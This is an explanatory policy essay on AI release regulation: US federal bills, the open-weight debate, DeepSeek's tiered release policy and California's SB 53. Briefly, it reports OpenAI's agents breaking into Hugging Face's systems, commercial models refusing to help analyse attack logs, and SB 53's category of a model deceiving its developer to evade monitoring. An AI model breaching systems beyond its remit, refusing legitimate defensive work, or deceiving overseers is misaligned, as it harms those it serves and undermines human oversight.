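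Amodei also mentions cars and drugs. Drug regulation supports his case, since a manufacturer must satisfy the regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. American carmakers, however, certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect, so the comparison with cars supports a milder approach. Whether AI needs approval before release, as drugs do, depends on how much harm a bad model could do before anyone withdrew it, and on whether anyone could withdraw it at all.

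### What the government can do now

The federal government already has a pre-release scheme, though it is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences, preclearance or permits under the framework, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

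Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic still had to halt access to its two most advanced models at the time because of restrictions the Commerce Department had imposed under export-control law. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law because Congress designed them to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell at home. But the episode showed that the government can already stop some releases, so legislators now have to decide whether it should do so under rules written for that purpose.

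The administration has continued to ask more of frontier developers. Its AI task force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The three journalists think the administration's current approach already amounts to approval before release.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would create a legal power to block the release of AI models. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

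| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model must meet federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes |

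Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, which comes closer to addressing the danger that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of development, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

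The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other duties would start only after 18 months. Four American firms released 44 major models in 2026 by mid-November. At that pace, they would release about 75 more before the duties began.

FRONTIER would give companies the most freedom, but it might leave them unsure what could get a model blocked. Without a binding standard, a developer cannot know in advance which test results officials will accept. MONITOR would require a decision on every advanced model, so a developer would at least get an answer before launch.

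The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, favours private verifiers because a market could attract former engineers from AI companies and specialists from the insurance industry. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government tester could be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

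Independence is the harder problem for private verifiers. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that fails a client's model may still lose the next contract, which gives it a reason to pass the model. Public officials don't have that incentive, although they may face political pressure.

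None of the three bills is close to becoming law. This Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in the next one. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor so far.

### Newcomers and established firms

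All developers must spend time and money on a compulsory review, but an established firm can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A newcomer with a single product has no income from it until the review ends. Established firms can also help write the standards, and may prefer tests that suit their own methods.

Supporters reply that the duties would cover only the largest models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill on emergency shutdowns, would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that can afford this can probably afford a review too. The reply is convincing for the smallest start-ups, but less so for a company that has just raised enough money to challenge the leaders. That company would be too large for the exemption, so a fixed deadline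 for the review would help it more.

Some proposals would license companies as well as models. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Jayapal wants to curb the power of large technology companies, and her framework would also stop firms from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But requiring a charter for every AI company would create a barrier for firms that have never built a dangerous model.

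### Whether the tests are good enough

A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still comply with some later. Suppose testers try n times to get a model to help with a weapon, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 refusals the testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. With a failure rate just under that limit, attackers who make 100,000 attempts could still succeed about 100 times.

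Even this calculation assumes that attackers are no more inventive than the testers and that the model behaves the same way in real use, and neither assumption can be relied on. But a tester who gets dangerous help from the model has shown that it can provide such help. Immature tests can therefore justify blocking a model more easily than certifying one as safe. That favours a power to block releases over a licensing system, because the public may take official approval as a guarantee.

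Testers must also be able to keep up with the number of releases. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler have proposed compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to review each model and could extend this by another 30. If all 44 of the models mentioned above had needed review, the agency would have had about four reviews under way at any time, or eight if it had extended every one. Their bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar rule in another proposal, arguing that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to meet its deadlines.

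More money would help, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But money cannot immediately produce a reliable test for a danger that scientists do not yet understand. Amodei's limit of four risk areas narrows this problem but does not solve it.

### Government leverage over companies

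A government with the power to approve models can use it to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before the export restrictions. Under a licensing law, officials could punish a company they disliked by delaying its next approval, without issuing an order against it.

Amodei acknowledges the danger and asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's October draft bill proposed such protections. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model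 evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

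The draft requires a hearing before a judge, which makes it harder for officials to act out of spite. But it also requires that a catastrophe be imminent, which prevents officials from acting on a serious danger that may take a year to materialise. Legislators could keep the hearing and lower the threshold for how imminent the danger must be.

The June restrictions also weaken the claim that companies are safer without a statute. A licensing law could leave officials with less discretion than they have now if it included stated grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal, but it would give them more discretion without those limits.

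### Developers abroad

An American approval requirement would do little to stop a laboratory in China from publishing a dangerous model. The July version of FRONTIER applied to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A foreign company that wants American customers might comply, but one that puts its weights online for free has much less to lose, and Americans could still download the model.

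A second bill from Gottheimer would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would protect federal computers, but it would not stop an attacker from using the same models against a hospital.

In the longer term, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible rules and joint control over the supply of advanced chips. Until such a coalition exists, requiring approval in the United States can delay a dangerous capability, but developers in other countries may still reach it. The delay can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software, though it is worth less if foreign developers are only weeks behind.

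### Approval and open weights

A mistaken approval does limited damage if the model is closed. Suppose a new test shows, three months after release, that a model gives real help with biological weapons. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it and end the danger after those three months. If its weights are public, people can go on using their copies for years.

A regulator has one chance to get the decision right on whether to approve the release of an open-weight model. It would have to test the model without any safeguards that users can remove. It would also have to consider what people could do by training the model further or combining it with better software, including software not yet written.

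A cautious regulator might never approve an open-weight release. The public would blame it for a disaster, but few people would notice the research and products lost through a refusal. Compulsory approval could then become a ban on open-weight frontier models, even though legislators never voted for one. If legislators set an explicit standard for open weights, they would at least have to decide how much irreversible risk to accept.

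The published details of the bills do not settle this. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer published the weights. That total included any later substantial modification, so a company that heavily modified someone else's open-weight model might have become a frontier developer itself. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights in their comparison of the three bills. An emergency order under SAFE could presumably stop a developer from distributing its weights, but it would not delete copies already downloaded.

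The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a law written for closed models can miss open ones. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. But the bill covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them could fall outside the law.

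## The case for open weights and the case for conditions on releasing them

Supporters of open weights think blocking open releases would make AI less safe and leave a few firms in control of it. Others expect some models to be too dangerous to publish, and want developers to meet conditions before releasing weights because they can't take them back afterward.

The two sides argued publicly in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied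 on 27 July in a statement on its website.

### The argument for open weights

Brooks had made much the same case a year before the letter, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Put together, the letter and the essay contain this argument:

1. Many independent examiners will find more of a model's faults than a few can.
2. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company can harm a large part of the economy.
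3. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt themselves.
4. Customers who have the weights do not depend on a single supplier.
5. The risks of open weights are not large or certain enough to outweigh these benefits.

Governments should therefore allow open weights by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

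The claim about examiners comes from open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Outside researchers who have the weights can study how a model behaves, look for weaknesses and build new safeguards. Brooks adds that before building a product on a model, a company can check it for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert secret entry points into the code it writes.

The comparison with open-source software is imperfect. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a repaired version and users install it. A developer can also publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but an attacker who benefits from the fault will keep the old copy. This scrutiny therefore protects honest users from a model's faults much better than it protects the public from attackers who exploit them.

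The export restrictions of June 2026 left Anthropic's customers without its two most advanced models for more than two weeks, an example of the second problem, dependence on a few closed models. A business with downloaded weights could have kept using its model. But a popular open-weight model can also become a common weak point, because a fault in it can carry over into the models that people build from it. By Brooks's figures, developers had already shared over 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025.

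After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face needed a model to analyse the attack logs. Commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, so the company used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A closed developer can prevent such refusals by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. This helps organisations approved in advance, but probably not a small hospital in the middle of an attack.

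Customers with the weights can also adapt a model to their own work and keep their data on their own computers. Amodei accepts this part of the letter. Brooks concedes that few firms may be able to afford to train frontier models, and that those willing to give them away may later stop or restrict commercial use. Customers can keep the copies they already have, but they have no guarantee of getting better models later.

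These benefits would not justify a release likely to cause a catastrophe, so the argument also needs its last premise. Brooks defends it by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He argues that a risk estimate should carry less weight when people have little confidence in it. He cites a 2025 international report that found experts divided on loss of control and could not determine whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. He also points out that a model's safeguards are only one layer of protection. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can control dangerous orders, and software firms can fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

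Part of this defence is now out of date. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Because Mythos Preview is a closed model, its abilities show what a future open release might offer an attacker, not what existing open models offer.

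The letter acknowledges that open weights carry risks, because a developer cannot control what people do with weights it has published, and nobody can easily track altered copies or undo the changes. It proposes responding to demonstrated harms and giving more people the means to test models. It asks the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions", but it does not explain how to judge whether a restriction is premature.

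### The argument for conditions

Amodei's reply rests on four premises:

1. It is very difficult to keep safeguards on a model that people have downloaded, or to monitor its use.
2. Nobody can withdraw published weights.
3. Some capabilities may help attackers more than defenders.
4. Only tests can show whether a particular model has such capabilities.

He concludes that the law should require tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether it is open or closed.

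Once people download a model's weights, the developer loses the control it would have over a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that users can then combine the model with others, or build it into an autonomous agent, without the developer knowing.

The same properties of open-weight models create both their benefits and their risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties: wider access, easier customisation, local use, and the developer's inability either to withdraw the model or to monitor it. Local use lets a hospital keep its records private, but it also hides an attacker's requests. Once the weights are public, no rule can remove the attacker's privacy while preserving the hospital's, so most proposals apply their conditions before release.

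Irreversibility matters even if an open and a closed model are equally harmful while people use them. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 1 a month for 20 months, but there is a chance p that it is dangerous and would also do harm of 50 a month. A one-month test would always show correctly whether the model is dangerous. Without the test, everyone finds out after a month of use.

If the model is closed, its developer can withdraw it after that month. Releasing it at once is worth 20(1 − p) + p(1 − 50) on average. Testing first loses a month's benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth 19(1 − p). Immediate release is therefore worth 1 − 50p more than testing first, so testing first is better if p is above 2%. If the weights are public, a dangerous model does harm for all 20 months, and immediate release is worth 20 − 1,000p on average. That is 1 − 981p more than testing first, so testing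 first is better if p is above about 0.1%.

In this example, a developer should therefore accept only about a twentieth as much risk with an open model as with a closed one. Real tests are less reliable than the one assumed here, and a release adds less harm if people could do the same damage with models they already have. Not knowing p, which Brooks could also raise as an objection, is a poor reason to skip an easy test when the mistake would be permanent. It is a better objection to a long or indefinite wait, which has greater drawbacks and may teach nobody anything.

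The letter's claim about defenders assumes that a model is as useful to them as it is to attackers. This is at least plausible in cybersecurity, because both sides can use the same model to find flaws, whether to exploit or repair them. Amodei expects biology to be different. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and supply of Covid-19 vaccines.

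Amodei worries that wide access will favour attackers, but he does not present this as a finding. He considers it at least as likely as not, and wants tests to settle the matter. *MAIAM* would rule out open weights for the most capable class of models and allow them for the two classes below. That rule would be simpler to apply, but it would also prevent the open release of a very capable model that turned out to be safe.

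### What Amodei asks for instead of a ban

Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejects a narrower ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He argues that this ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or terrorists, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

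His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This has little to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

To prevent this, he wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He also wants measures against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but they too favour targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

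Amodei proposes compulsory testing to address misuse and models that escape control. Laboratories and start-ups with less capable models would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too.

He does not specify in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails, but his June 2026 proposal would let the government block it. He thus opposes a ban on all open-weight releases but would let officials block particular ones.

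### Release in stages

Staged release is a middle option between publishing the weights at once and never publishing them. Developers widen access step by step and can stop if they discover a danger.

The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends staged release for risks in its "yellow zone", which are tolerable only if developers and the platforms that host their models take precautions.

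Özcan and colleagues propose two further steps. The first is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The second is a verified-access programme that lets approved researchers download the weights under security rules, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. For some frontier models, access might never go beyond this stage.

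A stage of a release is useful only if the developer learns something from it about the next stage. A month of access through a paid interface shows how people use a model with the developer's filters on, but gives much less evidence of what they will do without them. Letting only approved users download the weights is a more realistic trial, but a single user who leaks them can turn it into a full release.

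The timetable must also depend on the results. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, a day ahead of schedule. A gap that short gives a developer little time to learn from early use, and a date announced in advance is awkward to abandon.

### Release after a capability test

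A developer can also test how dangerous a model could be if misused before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The company delayed the release and trained a copy of the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

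This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as one way to judge open-weight models. It excludes dangers that would exist without the release, but small increases can compound across releases. If each release may add up to 5% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the risk by 63% even though every developer stays within the limit. Developers therefore also need to compare a model's risk with a fixed limit, or at least review the cumulative trend, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends.

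OpenAI carried out its assessment without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because one developer's caution achieves little if another releases a similar model without testing it.

Brooks is closer to Amodei here than the title of his essay suggests. He would accept, if necessary, a duty on frontier developers to obtain a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with government testing bodies and record the reasons for their decision. His scheme would still let the developer publish the weights unless there was confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, whereas Amodei's would let the government stop the release. The two could reach opposite decisions from the same inconclusive test report, depending on who they think must prove whether the release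 is safe.

American policy does not yet require such a test. On 4 August 2026, the White House presented leading AI companies with a framework for voluntary reviews, and it planned to exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government could still ask to review an exempt model after a leap in its capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. A review after the weights are public could warn defenders but could not prevent the release.

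### Release after a closed equivalent has been out for a set time

Brooks mentions that some AI researchers want "enforced gaps" between closed and open releases, though he does not say how long the gaps should last. Under such a rule, a new ability would first be released in a closed model, and other developers would have to wait a set time before publishing the weights of a model with equal ability. During that time, the closed developer could watch for misuse and defenders could prepare.

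The right length for the delay depends on the danger. If software companies need four months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a six-month delay would give them enough time before open models catch up. But if health authorities need three years to prepare for an engineered virus, they would still be unprepared for two and a half years after the release.

Even six months without incident would be weaker evidence than it seems, because people would have used the closed model with its safeguards on. Someone would also have to decide when two models are equally capable, perhaps separately for each kind of risk.

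Brooks's main objection is that a permanent gap would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best models, which he calls "digital feudalism". A fixed delay would also give closed developers a lead by law. An open developer that reached a new ability first would have to wait for a closed competitor to catch up, and then wait out the delay.

A gap of this kind already exists to some extent without a rule, though it will last only as long as open developers remain behind. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports a Silicon Valley consensus that leading Chinese open-weight models are roughly six months behind the best American models. He suggests that Chinese officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop a release.

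### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which combines several of these designs. According to press reports, its rules cover four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek assesses each risk by asking first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can make the risk acceptable. The company judges releasing the weights for download separately from offering access through its website or API, so a model may pass for online use and fail for open release. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without its online service's filters, because those filters do not come with the weights.

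It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the world's leading models available through controlled interfaces. This comparison places the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
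| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and obtains approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The analysis must also show a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve |

DeepSeek's red lines are the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. At L2, it prefers safeguards that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). It estimates both the risk a release adds by itself and how much the release adds to the cumulative risk. DeepSeek also promises to publish a summary of the test results and the reasons for its decision with each release, which would give outsiders something to check.

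Separate tiers for different capabilities are better than a single overall score, because a model can be mediocre in general but unusually good at finding security flaws. A developer can't release only the harmless part of a set of weights, so the strictest tier that applies to a model presumably has to determine the conditions for its release.

The lower tiers can shift when other developers release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyberattack test, the frontier is at 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without having changed. This makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but it also means that one careless release by another developer can relax DeepSeek's own rules.

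DeepSeek also judges itself, through an ethics committee of at least seven members drawn from its management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether a company will keep such promises when they conflict with its commercial interests. There is also some more independent evidence. 程 reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI published an assessment of one of DeepSeek's models in November, and that DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment.

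Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) makes clear that DeepSeek has not withheld any particular model under the policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights. The policy's first real test will come when a model reaches L3.

### Signs of tiered rules from Beijing

China's government has so far encouraged its companies to publish weights, though it could stop them. Cheung and Wang explain this partly by China's shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Published weights let developers worldwide improve Chinese models and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to those models. They also let Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces run a model offline, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

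Some Chinese scholars nevertheless want stricter rules for the strongest models. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle keep core technology that affects national security closed, or release it only within strict limits.

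By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining this reasoning to the public. The Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, but no such limits have become law.

Chen's tiers resemble DeepSeek's, but they also serve as export controls, which keep valuable technology in the country whether or not it is dangerous to the public. A government that wanted only to protect its lead might hold back a harmless model and allow the release of a weaker one that could help someone make a weapon. The legal scholar Huang Li is closer to the safety argument, because she wants to prohibit publishing weights that could reveal how to make biological or chemical weapons or how to find flaws in computer systems.

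Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for guarding against loss of control. A major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model or a laboratory demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen might push the government toward control. Even then, officials might order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and still permit open release. It is therefore too early to count on Chinese rules to fill the gap in an American approval system.

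### Commercial interests

Nearly every party would profit from the policy it recommends. Nvidia sells the chips that models need, so it gains from every additional model, as Axios notes. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that can build on free weights. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so strong free alternatives threaten its prices. Chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, but both signed the letter, though OpenAI's executives have expressed scepticism about open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

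Chinese developers use open releases to win attention and trust. A Zhipu director said that American customers would not accept a paid interface from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to release its models openly to enter their market. Alibaba can sell cloud services to people who use its models. It kept the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of the best version of Qwen 3.8. It sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host that version.

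These interests are a reason to check each party's factual claims, but they are not proof that a claim is false. Amodei's warning about biology may be correct even though Anthropic would benefit if people believed it, and the same is true of Nvidia's claim about defenders.

### The factual questions in dispute

The signatories and Amodei agree that developers lose control of published weights and that open models can bring large benefits. They differ on how the benefits and risks compare, which depends largely on three questions of fact:

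1. **How much does a release add to the harm that attackers can do, after allowing for what defenders gain from it?** The case for conditions is strong if attackers gain much more, and it may be strong for biology but weak for cyberattacks.
2. **Do outsiders with the weights find and repair important faults that developers and selected testers would miss?** If they seldom do, openness loses much of its claim to improve safety.
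3. **Does open release make customers and competitors less dependent on a few firms?** If those who control the chips and the cloud services keep their power anyway, a restriction on weights would cost less than Brooks fears.

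## What transparency laws and agreements require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they handle the risks of their models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have copied most of its definitions and duties. Six large companies have also promised the White House to allow outside audits, though the promise is not legally binding.

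### Who falls under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Planned computing power also counts toward this threshold, so a company can fall under the law before it finishes training its first frontier model.

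Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a big company cannot escape these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would take on the heavier duties only in January 2028.

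Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
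- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some serious dangers fall outside this definition. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is arguably overseeing the model, so the attack might not count. Thousands of small frauds would not count either, because no single incident would be large enough.

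The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's open-weight model. This is stricter than the comparison OpenAI made before it released gpt-oss, which included existing models. It also prevents one developer's careless release from lowering the legal standard for later ones.

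### The safety framework and the transparency report

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the tests and the point at which a capability counts as dangerous.

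The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. This lets outsiders see when a developer lowers its standards, though perhaps only after it has released a model under the new ones.

The law also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report can be part of a system card. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. This is close to the short fact sheet that Perault proposed.

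Large frontier developers must add to their reports summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their frameworks. A summary can omit much that a scientist would want to know, such as how many times testers tried to get past a safeguard. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification to a model is substantial enough to need a new report, which gives considerable discretion to a company that updates its models every few weeks.

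Release, for this purpose, means making a model available to someone outside the company to use, modify or copy. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months before it has to publish anything about that model.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

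### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
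- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

These definitions are narrow. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone was hurt. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. Developers may report lesser events voluntarily, and members of the public can also report incidents.

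California's Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymised information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

Large frontier developers must also send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Officials can therefore learn of a danger from a model that the public doesn't know exists. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they carry out, so a company that does few of them will have little to report.

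SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another department who finds a hidden test result is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

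A large developer must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. It must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except those accused in a report. In court, if an employee shows that protected activity probably contributed to the alleged retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

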